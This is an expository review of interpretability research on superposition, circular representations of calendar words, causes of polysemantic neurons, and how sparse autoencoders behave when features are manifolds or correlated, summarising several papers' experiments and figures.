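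A better test compares a word on its own with the same word in context. Given a list containing only "Beatles", the autoencoder barely reconstructs the word. On real chunks, it reconstructs "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with R² values above 0.5. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its reconstruction. If interference were only noise, the word would be easiest to reconstruct on its own. When a chunk contains related words but not "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false positive. "Christmas" has a readout of only 0.2 on its own, and context also improves its reconstruction in 81% of samples. For "mbar", a unit of pressure that occurs with words such as "barometric", context helps in every sample.

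Such a reconstruction is partly a guess based on the other words. This affects how to interpret clusters of related features, which researchers have also found in language models. Even words that the autoencoder reconstructs with an R² below 0.3 lie near words of related meaning. A word's position can therefore reflect which words it occurs with, even if the network has kept too little information to determine whether the word itself is present.

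In an autoencoder with 800 hidden dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition, using a recovery threshold of 0.5. That threshold is lenient, since a linear decoder can reach an R² of exactly 0.5 for two independent features that share one dimension. The 522 words are also the most frequent. Frequent words account for much of the variance, so the autoencoder can give them nearly separate dimensions. Such a word passes the linear test whether or not interference helps it, so the figure of 522 doesn't measure how many words benefit from constructive interference.

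The geometry also depends on the width of the autoencoder. With 200 dimensions, the word directions form clear clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters are weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restores them. As width grows, the months become nearly orthogonal while the rarer Roman numerals still lie in order. Increasing the chunk size adds more words to each chunk, but fewer principal components then explain 95% of the variance, and a linear probe can reproduce more of the autoencoder's output. The choice of 20 records therefore partly determines how much constructive interference is found.

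### Words that are present and values that vary

Correlations between inputs cannot explain every circle. Networks trained on modular addition also arrange numbers in circles, even when no two numbers occur together more often than any others. To account for these, Prieto and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of feature:

- A **presence-coding feature** is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can recover, such as whether a word is "cat". Nothing requires different features of this kind to form a pattern, so any pattern has to come from correlations and limited room.
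- A **value-coding feature** is a number that a linear probe can recover, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. Plotting two such numbers against each other can produce a map or a circle without any superposition.

They tested the distinction on two tasks with uncorrelated inputs. One was addition modulo 113. In the other, a network received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and had to classify the direction from one to the other as one of eight compass directions. A linear probe trained on some of the city vectors predicted the coordinates of other cities with an average R² of 0.98. For addition, the values corresponding to these coordinates were sines and cosines.

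Prieto and colleagues then replaced parts of the vectors with their averages. In one test they kept only the subspace that holds the value-coding features, replacing over 90% of the dimensions. In the other they replaced only that subspace.

| Task | Accuracy before editing | Only value-coding subspace kept | Value-coding subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City directions | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
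| Modular addition | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

Guessing at random among the possible answers would give 12.5% for directions and 0.9% for addition. Both networks rely on the value-coding features, though the small losses in the middle column suggest that the rest of the vectors helps a little.

The distinction between presence-coding and value-coding features changes what a circle implies about the linear representation hypothesis. If the month circle comes from correlated presence-coding features, each month can still have its own direction, and the length along that direction shows how strongly the network represents the month. Prieto and colleagues conclude that such circles need not contradict the hypothesis. Value-coding features are harder to reconcile with it, because scaling the cosine of an angle gives the cosine of a different angle or a number that is not a cosine. This violates Chris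 Olah's requirement that scaling a feature should change only its intensity.

There is evidence for placing calendar words in language models in either category. They are correlated in text, and the seven spokes of the weekday circle look like separate presence-coding features. GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do calendar arithmetic, as one would expect if correlations produced the circles. Yet in Mistral 7B, editing the angle on the circle changes the model's answers to calendar questions. A circle could form because of correlations and later be used in a calculation. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two in real models to future work.

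### Circles from symmetry in text

Another derivation of circles starts from counts of word pairs and does not involve an autoencoder. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, study word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. They measure the association between words i and j as

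Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the two words, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding them together in a window of text. M is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by chance. Earlier work had shown that word2vec learns vectors whose dot products approximately match M.

The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are. A made-up example with the four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose the association is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors have exactly those dot products:

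| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 1, 0) |
| Summer | (1, 0, 1) |
| Autumn | (1, −1, 0) |
| Winter | (1, 0, −1) |

The first coordinate is the same for every season, and the other two place the seasons in order around a circle.

For twelve months, the same symmetry makes the principal components sine and cosine waves that complete one cycle per year, two cycles, and so on. In Wikipedia, the association falls roughly exponentially with distance. A wave with n cycles then has an amplitude proportional to

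1/√(1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ sets how quickly the association fades. The slowest wave is the largest, so the top two components show a circle. The faster waves add ripples like those in the curve for character counts. Years do not wrap around, so they lie on an open curve with ripples.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings trained on English Wikipedia and with the activations of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. The shapes matched well, and some of the exceptions have obvious causes. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, and the years of the two world wars put kinks in the timeline because so many articles discuss them. The theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for real text, so it predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not their absolute size.

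In their most informative experiment, they removed the direct evidence for the circle by setting the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order because their associations with many other words also vary by season. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" does the opposite. The edit changed only 144 of the 625 million entries in the association table for 25,000 words. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

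Both accounts trace the circle to words that occur together and rely on a few components capturing much of the pattern, but their other premises are quite different.

| | Prieto and colleagues | Karkada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the vectors have to do | Rebuild the list of words in a chunk | Reproduce the associations between words |
| Condition for a circle | Cyclic correlations, with few dimensions or a penalty on large weights | Associations that depend only on distance |
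| Effect of ample dimensions | The circle disappears | The circle remains |
| Nonlinearity | A ReLU in the decoder | None |

The difference at large widths matters most for the superposition hypothesis. An autoencoder with enough dimensions does best by storing every word separately, because it gains nothing from similarity between words. An embedding model must keep January close to February however many dimensions it has, because it has to reproduce their similarity. If language models behave like the embedding model, finding the months arranged in a circle doesn't show whether a language model is short of dimensions.

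### From word lists to language models

A language model predicts the next word, whereas the bag-of-words autoencoder only rebuilds words already in its input. Prieto and colleagues came closer to a language model by training a small transformer to list, at each position, every word that had appeared so far. The transformer also developed clusters of related words and an ordered circle of months. But it could do this task by remembering its input, without predicting anything.

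The autoencoder also differs from a language model in its unit of text. A chunk of 20 records can mention both January and February, so the autoencoder can use one to help reconstruct the other. In a language model, researchers usually measure the circle at a token that names a single month. The months are mutually exclusive at that token, like the anticorrelated features in the 2022 toy models, which ended up in opposite directions. Information about the surrounding text could still bring neighbouring months together, but the autoencoder does not show how this would happen.

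Karkada and colleagues offer more direct evidence because their predictions match the shapes in Gemma. However, they removed the associations between months only from the word embeddings and did not retrain Gemma on altered text. Their theory also leaves out context, even though Gemma's representation of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Exact translation symmetry also does not predict the spacing of years in GPT-2, where recent years are further apart than older ones.

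Word statistics are therefore a plausible source of the calendar circles in language models, but nobody has shown that they are the cause. Researchers could test this decisively by training similar models on texts with different seasonal patterns and checking whether the circles change as predicted. They would still need interventions to find out what a model does with the circles, which is a separate question from where they come from.

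### Is linear superposition still superposition?

The name "linear superposition" fits poorly with the original theory. Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear models do not exhibit superposition, and they treated PCA as an alternative to it. Prieto and colleagues describe PCA on correlated features as a form of superposition. Under the formal definition from 2022, a linear representation exhibits superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. This definition does not settle the disagreement because, taken literally, it includes every network with fewer dimensions than features, even one that stores some features at right angles and drops the rest.

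Shi and colleagues propose two measures of whether overlapping directions let a network store anything extra, and the measures differ for the two features that are always equal. The packing degree is the number of features that a decoder can recover per dimension, which is 2 here. The superposition benefit is the reduction in error compared with the best network of the same width whose feature directions are all orthogonal. It is zero here because the orthogonal network can store only the first feature and its decoder can output that value twice.

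This argument extends to any set of features whose covariance matrix has rank m or less. At most m of the features determine all the others, so a network could store those at right angles and compute the rest with a linear decoder. Overlap can spread the information over more features and reduce the size of the weights, but it does not increase how much information m dimensions can hold. In this case, linear superposition is ordinary linear compression, and the network represents more features than dimensions only because some of the features are redundant.

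Real text is only approximately low-rank, so overlap can reduce the error there. The 4,073 words that need a nonlinear decoder are also much closer to what the 2022 theory describes, since the decoder has to filter out interference to recover them. Correlations can help in such a network too. In the "Beatles" example, related words raise the readout, and the ReLU suppresses it when "Beatles" is absent.

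## Polysemantic neurons when there is room for every feature

A polysemantic neuron is a reliable sign that a network has too few neurons for its features only if nothing else makes neurons polysemantic. Researchers often treat it as such a sign, but the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several other possible causes, such as orthogonal features that do not line up with the neurons. Chance is another possible cause, since it can put two features on the same neuron at the start of training.

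### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, gave the shortage account a mathematical form. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. The features' capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions, and in the pentagon they add up to exactly 2.

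Minimising the loss then means dividing a fixed amount of capacity among the features. At the optimum, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has only part of a dimension. A few features may be so important that adding capacity reduces the loss by more than this right up to a full dimension, so each gets a dimension to itself. The least important features get no capacity. Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns, because with increasing returns each feature gets a full dimension or none.

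Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a small network that has to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², a sum of squared features weighted by their importance vᵢ, with fewer neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The returns depend on the kurtosis k, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is high for a feature that is usually close to zero and occasionally large. If k is 3 or less, features never share. Otherwise, a feature has part of a dimension when

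2t/(k − 1) < vᵢ < t

where the threshold t depends on how many dimensions are available. For example, suppose a feature is active with probability p and is then equally likely to be positive or negative, always with the same magnitude. Its kurtosis is 1/p, so it never shares if it is active on a third of inputs or more. If it is active on a tenth of them, it shares when its importance is between 0.22t and t.

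When there are at least as many dimensions as features, every feature can have a full dimension, and the network can compute the sum without error. But this does not guarantee monosemantic neurons. Capacity stays the same when all the feature directions rotate together, so it doesn't determine whether they line up with neurons. Scherlis and colleagues mention rotated features as another cause of polysemanticity and set them aside. Their theory also describes the best solution, but training may reach a different one.

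### Chance overlap at the start of training

*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) describes how a neuron could come to represent several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Before training, a network's weights are random, so each feature has a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the rest. Training can amplify that small advantage until the neuron represents the feature alone. If the same neuron happens to have the strongest connection to both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both, even if other neurons remain unused. The paper offers this as a second cause of polysemanticity that can operate alongside a shortage of neurons.

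Their model is close to the original toy model. It has n features and m hidden neurons, with m at least as large as n, and its output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

Unlike the original, it has no bias. The inputs are one-hot, meaning that exactly one feature is active at a time, always at strength 1. Training also includes an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. When only feature i is active, those activations are simply the entries of Wᵢ, so the total loss is

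L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

The first term is zero if every feature direction has length 1, and the second is zero if no two directions have a positive overlap. Giving each feature its own neuron meets both conditions. So does putting two features on one neuron, with weights of 1 and −1. The L1 penalty is the same for both arrangements, so the monosemantic one does not have a lower loss.

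The penalty does favour directions that lie along single neurons. A vector of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it uses one neuron, but an L1 norm of 10 if it spreads evenly over 100. To see how training concentrates a feature, ignore the other features for a moment. Apart from constant factors, each nonzero weight w in Wᵢ then changes at the rate

d|w|/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|w| − λ

The first part pushes large weights up faster than small ones, while the second pushes them all down equally. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow, and those below it shrink. Suppose a feature has three remaining weights, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and λ is 0.056. The squared length of Wᵢ is 0.90, so the upward pushes are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. Only the first exceeds λ, so only the 0.7 weight grows. The threshold rises as the small weights disappear, and after a time roughly proportional to 1/λ, only one weight remains. Lecomte and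 colleagues call this a winner-take-all dynamic.

Noise in the neurons can apparently cause incidental polysemanticity too, and a later workshop version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024), lists it as a cause alongside regularisation. One reason to expect this is that training with noise adds three implicit terms to the loss, as Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*. These terms make neurons fire sparsely and specialise in the features that vary most.

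The kind of noise matters, however. Independent Gaussian noise of equal size on every neuron looks the same after any rotation, so in a linear hidden layer it could not favour the neurons' own axes. Noise might also produce polysemantic neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons, which would make features more likely to overlap. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, training noise such as dropout, which switches off neurons at random, may lead a network to store features redundantly.

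### Counting the collisions

When two features concentrate on the same neuron, the signs of their weights determine whether it stays polysemantic. If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative and the ReLU removes it from the output, so nothing pushes the features apart and both stay on the neuron. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision. If the signs are the same, which they call a malign collision, each feature produces a false readout of the other, and the loss pushes both weights down. One or both soon fall to zero, so the neuron no longer represents both features.

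The expected number of collisions follows from symmetry. Each feature is equally likely to have its strongest initial weight on any of the m neurons, so two features choose the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, which gives an expected

n(n − 1)/(2m)

colliding pairs. For 100 features and 100 neurons, this is 4,950/100, or about 50. Half of the collisions should involve opposite signs, which leaves about 25 that persist. The general formula for these is n(n − 1)/(4m), or approximately n²/(4m).

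Lecomte and colleagues tested the formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons when there are 256 neurons and 4 when there are 4,096, or 16 per feature. They report that the number of polysemantic neurons followed this trend and that the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The formula is only a rough guide when the numbers of features and neurons are similar, because it counts a neuron with three features three times, once for each pair. It also assumes that the strongest weight at the start stays the strongest, which they expect is most likely but have not proved.

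Avoiding these collisions takes far more neurons than there are features, whereas fixing a shortage takes only one neuron per feature. The expected number of persistent collisions falls to one when m is about n²/4, which is 2,500 neurons for 100 features and 25 million for 10,000. Lecomte and colleagues therefore suggest intervening in training instead of enlarging the network. For instance, one could duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy would keep one of the two features.

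### Features that never occur together

With one-hot inputs, two features can share a neuron without penalty because they are never active at the same time. A commenter on the post predicted that the result would be very sensitive to this choice. The commenter expected polysemanticity to fall sharply if each feature were instead active independently with probability p, and probably to fall to zero if p was high enough and training long enough.

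When two features share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 and are both active at strength 1, they cancel, and the network outputs zero for both. This adds 2p² to the average squared error, where p is the fraction of inputs on which each feature is active. The added error is 0.02 when p is a tenth and 0.0002 when p is a hundredth.

Lecomte replied that one-hot inputs are still fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, and that he expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time. He agreed that this would be good to test. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* similarly argues that when features are sparse, inputs containing any given two of them are rare, so there is only a weak incentive to align features with separate neurons, which regularisation or the randomness of training may outweigh.

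The L1 penalty also makes it hard to separate two features after they have settled on one neuron. Suppose the direction of one feature tilts by a small angle φ towards an unused neuron. The error on inputs that contain both features falls in proportion to φ², but the penalty rises in proportion to φ. For a small enough tilt, the rise always exceeds the fall, so small steps of gradient descent would not move the feature to the unused neuron, however often the two features occur together. Longer training alone is therefore unlikely to separate them. The commenter may still be right, but only if co-occurrence keeps the features apart earlier in training, while each still has weights on many neurons. The commenter proposed testing the idea by training the same model with different rates of co-occurrence and counting the polysemantic neurons.

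A later theoretical paper, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), describes a different kind of mixing. It concludes that SAE latents mix features that are often active together, whether or not those features are positively correlated. An SAE can use fewer latents by merging such features, much as the 2022 toy model merged correlated pairs. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, features can share a neuron because they never appear together. More co-occurrence could therefore reduce that kind of polysemanticity and increase the kind described for SAEs.

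### From the toy model to real neurons

Lecomte and colleagues' argument applies only where the neurons form a privileged basis. The same commenter asked why the model needed an L1 penalty at all, since features that are never active together could share neurons without one. The reply was that every neuron would then respond to many features, but only because the hidden layer would have no privileged basis. The result is therefore relevant to a transformer's MLP neurons but not to its residual stream.

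Even for MLP neurons, the toy model is unrealistic in two ways. First, networks rarely have an L1 penalty on their activations, as Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge, and their privileged bases usually have other causes, such as activation functions. Lecomte and colleagues suggest studying whether these other causes also produce a winner-take-all dynamic. Second, an activation function would interfere with how features share a neuron. The toy model's hidden layer is linear, so a neuron can represent one feature with positive values and another with negative ones, but a ReLU would erase the negative values. Lecomte and colleagues propose that two features might instead share a neuron if they never occur in the same context and the network can use context to tell them apart.

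Sharing by sign also limits each neuron to two features, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described a language-model neuron that responds to at least four. Some overlaps in real models seem too regular to be accidental. *Signal in the Noise* reports interference between semantically unrelated SAE features that follows shared patterns in two separately trained small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small.

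The toy model establishes that one cannot infer a shortage of dimensions from polysemantic neurons alone. Whether one can infer superposition depends on the definition. If superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, these networks have polysemantic neurons without it. Shi and colleagues instead define superposition as features having overlapping directions that a decoder can still recover, although they state this definition for networks with fewer dimensions than features. Two features that share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 have both properties, since their directions overlap and a ReLU decoder recovers both. These are the antipodal pairs of the 2022 toy model, but here they form even though the network has enough dimensions for every feature.

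The other causes listed in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* leave the feature directions orthogonal or do without such directions altogether. One example is a network that multiplies two independent numbers x and y. It can approximate the product by computing

(x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Neurons that help compute the first term fire when either number is large, so a researcher who varies one number at a time would call them polysemantic. Yet the problem has only two dimensions, and the network has enough room for both. One could equally say that x + y and x − y are the real features.

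None of this shows that large models have spare room. GPT-4's short explanations accounted for more than half the variance of only 5,203 of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, or under 2%, but that could be due to a shortage of dimensions, rotated features or chance. The post that cites this figure doesn't demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and it describes superposition as the probable cause of a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe. The distinction matters in practice because methods for disentangling a small number of underlying variables can work when features are merely rotated, but may fail when features outnumber dimensions.

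### Several senses of one word

Some neurons may look polysemantic only because researchers classify their inputs by meaning. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers could be combining two concepts or detecting the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tries to distinguish these possibilities by comparing MLP activations for four kinds of sentence pair.

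| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | One sense of "bank" in both sentences | A money bank and a river bank |
| **Different word** | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

They used 407 words with at least two clearly different senses, taken from texts in which people had labelled each word's sense. In all nine language models they tested, with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for one word with two meanings than for two words with one meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076.

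To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divided the difference between these two similarities by the gap between the most similar kind of pair (same word and meaning) and the least similar kind (different word and meaning). A ratio above zero means that sharing a word contributes more to similarity than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers. They conclude that the effect does not simply come from the word embeddings at the model's input, but by their criterion, that conclusion would require a higher ratio in the MLP layers than in the embeddings, where it was between 0.71 and 0.88. The figures seem to fit better with a signal that enters with the word and fades as the model resolves the word's meaning.

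The effect on counts of polysemantic neurons is modest so far. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences, about 57% of the input pairs that activated the flagged neurons shared a word. But the sentences had been chosen for their ambiguous words, and the researchers caution that 57% is not a general error rate. Correcting the scores for neurons that reliably detect a particular word reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's layer 6 and 10.4% on average across layers. They call these estimates conservative because they considered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

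SAEs have the same problem. For these ambiguous words, 18% to 36% of the active latents responded about equally to both senses. In GPT-2, an SAE with four times as many latents gave nearly the same proportion, so the extra latents did little to separate the senses, as one would expect if latents represent words. However, the measure also includes latents that represent neither a word nor a meaning. One responds similarly to both senses of 232 words and is active on 47.5% of inputs, far too often to identify any particular word. Ait Hou and Hwa nevertheless interpret it as encoding word form.

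They do not dispute that neurons which respond to every sense of a word may be useful to the model, but they claim that such neurons are not evidence of superposition, since the word itself can be the feature. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the similar example of a direction that tracks entropy. It would seem to respond to both heat and the mixing of gases, so a researcher who knew little thermodynamics might call it polysemantic. Shared words cannot explain every case, though, because image classifiers such as InceptionV1 also have polysemantic neurons.

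## What sparse autoencoders return when the assumptions fail

An SAE describes activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, whatever their real structure. Many SAE latents respond to one recognisable thing, and researchers often treat this as evidence that language models use sparse, one-dimensional features. Such latents support the assumptions only if they would be harder to find when the assumptions are false.

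The usual measure of interpretability is a poor test of this. A language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the latents could still score highly. A random network gives different tokens different activations, which may be enough to produce latents for particular words. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result for SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values, which scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations but not all.

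### Tiling a circle

Suppose the values of one feature lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point exactly, even though latent strengths can't be negative. But an L1 penalty on those strengths favors using more latents. Reconstructing a point midway between two of the four directions takes a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a latent pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1.

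The table gives the penalty for evenly spaced latents when the two nearest ones reconstruct each point exactly.

| Number of latents | Average total strength | Highest total strength | Share of the circle on which each latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 50% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 25% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 8% |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with twenty-four latents reconstructs a circular feature no more accurately than one with four, but it has a lower sparsity penalty. Each of the twenty-four latents covers only a short arc, an arrangement called tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle and found that they tiled it. The total loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents. If the circle represented hue, each latent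 might have a simple label such as "turquoise", even though the data would contain a single two-dimensional feature.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove that the L1 penalty favours extra directions more generally. A penalty with weight λ makes the SAE reduce each strength by λ, because this lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. If two perpendicular latents are active, the reconstruction falls short by λ along each, and so by 1.41λ along the diagonal between them. A new latent on that diagonal initially reduces the error by 1.41λ per unit of strength and adds only λ to the penalty, so it lowers the loss even though the first two latents already span the plane.

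The proof assumes that every input gets the best possible strengths, which a trained encoder may not compute. It also does not apply to TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty and keep only the k strongest latents on each input. But if k is smaller than the number of dimensions a feature needs, a TopK SAE still needs many directions to reconstruct the feature accurately. With one active latent per point, keeping the error within a tenth of the circle's radius takes 32 latents, and within a hundredth takes 315.

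An SAE may split data that contains no curve. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

### Whether latents pile up on common manifolds

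A latent that tiles a common manifold is not available to represent a rarer feature. Michaud and colleagues model this trade-off by assuming that features occupy orthogonal subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature. The SAE then has to divide its N latents among the features to minimise

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it is present. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent. If all features are like this, the SAE learns the N most common ones.

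For manifolds, the model assumes that the loss falls in proportion to n^(−β), so a small β means that extra latents go on helping for longer. It also assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a large α means that frequencies fall off quickly. If α is less than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, it grows only as

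N^((1+β)/(1+α))

and the number of features found per latent tends to zero as the SAE gets larger.

A single manifold can use most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, only the most common feature was a manifold. When its β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. A simple calculation gives the same figure. Adding a latent to a manifold that already has n reduces the loss in proportion to βn^(−1−β), while the first latent for the i-th most common feature reduces it in proportion to i^(−1.5). With β = 0.05 and nearly 100 million latents on the manifold, the two reductions are equal at about the three-millionth feature.

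Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs behave this way. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, low enough for latents to pile up under most of their guesses for α. One of those guesses came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents by how often they were active and found that the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic axes. From these slopes they inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their model is −(1+α), so the measurements seem to put α below zero, where no pile-up would occur. Latent frequencies are also an unreliable guide to feature frequencies if SAEs split features.

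The best evidence against a pile-up comes from manifolds with varying radius. When the radius ranged from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, probably because the encoder has one fixed threshold for each latent. In the eight-latent tiling above, a latent must switch off 45 degrees from its direction, which requires a threshold of about 0.71 at radius 1. With that threshold, the latent would stay on until 69 degrees at radius 2 and would never switch on at radius 0.7. The circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 vary in radius, so this case is probably more realistic than a fixed radius.

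Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with almost identical directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined further, those neighbours were never active across 250 million tokens. SAEs trained on InceptionV1 had many more near-identical latents, which could simply be duplicates. Heavy tiling therefore looks unlikely in Gemma, though milder tiling remains possible. The researchers were also unsure how rippled manifolds would behave.

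### Compact groups and scattered pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for milder tiling directly. They say an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents, with no more latents than the manifold has dimensions in activation space, can reconstruct every point on it. Otherwise, the latents tile the manifold in one of two ways. In shattering, different regions activate almost entirely different latents. In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap, but no group that small can reconstruct the whole manifold.

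One synthetic test placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on sums of a few shapes at a time. With very few active latents, the SAEs shattered the shapes. They captured the shapes best with about four active latents and diluted them with more. An SAE can therefore capture a manifold, but only within a limited range of settings.

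They next trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with sparsity settings of 64, 128 and 256 active latents. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, accuracy kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, so the SAEs were diluting the manifolds.

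The individual latents still looked meaningful. On the curve for years, most SAEs had latents for the final digit, active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. On the weekday circle, latents responded to particular days. The boundaries between their regions depended on the type of SAE, with TopK dividing the space by angle and L1 dividing it with straight lines, so part of the pattern came from the SAE. We would also expect a latent for Tuesday if the model has a separate spoke for each day, as Gupta and colleagues found, so finding one doesn't show whether the model has seven features or one.

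If an SAE reconstructs activations well, a group of latents must preserve a manifold's shape even when no single latent does, but finding the right group is difficult. Bhalla and colleagues took the three best latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperatures) and tried several ways of grouping them. Statistics about which latents are active together separated the three manifolds, but similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the calendar circles, did not. The successful approach also found an unexpected manifold for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The test with nine latents was small, and the researchers describe grouping after training as a workaround.

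### Too few active latents

Correlations between features can make an SAE learn the wrong directions even when the true features are one-dimensional and orthogonal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that this happens when the SAE's L0, the average number of latents active per input, is too low. Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, with no single correct value.

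The smallest experiment has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average, and the first is positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature, but did not mix with one another. When the correlations were negative, these latents gained a negative component of the first feature instead.

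Suppose an SAE has no latent for feature B, which is active at strength 1 on half of all inputs. The best constant guess is to add 0.5 of B every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. Suppose also that feature A is active on half of all inputs, and that B is active on 80% of the inputs with A and 20% of those without it. The SAE can then add 0.2 of B every time and another 0.6 whenever A's latent is active. This reduces the error to 0.16, but A's latent then points 31 degrees away from A. If A and B were independent, A's latent could not improve on the constant guess. As in constructive interference, one feature helps to predict another, but here the prediction corrupts the direction that researchers will interpret.

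In a larger experiment, with 50 orthogonal features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and by that standard they would reject the correct one. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct.

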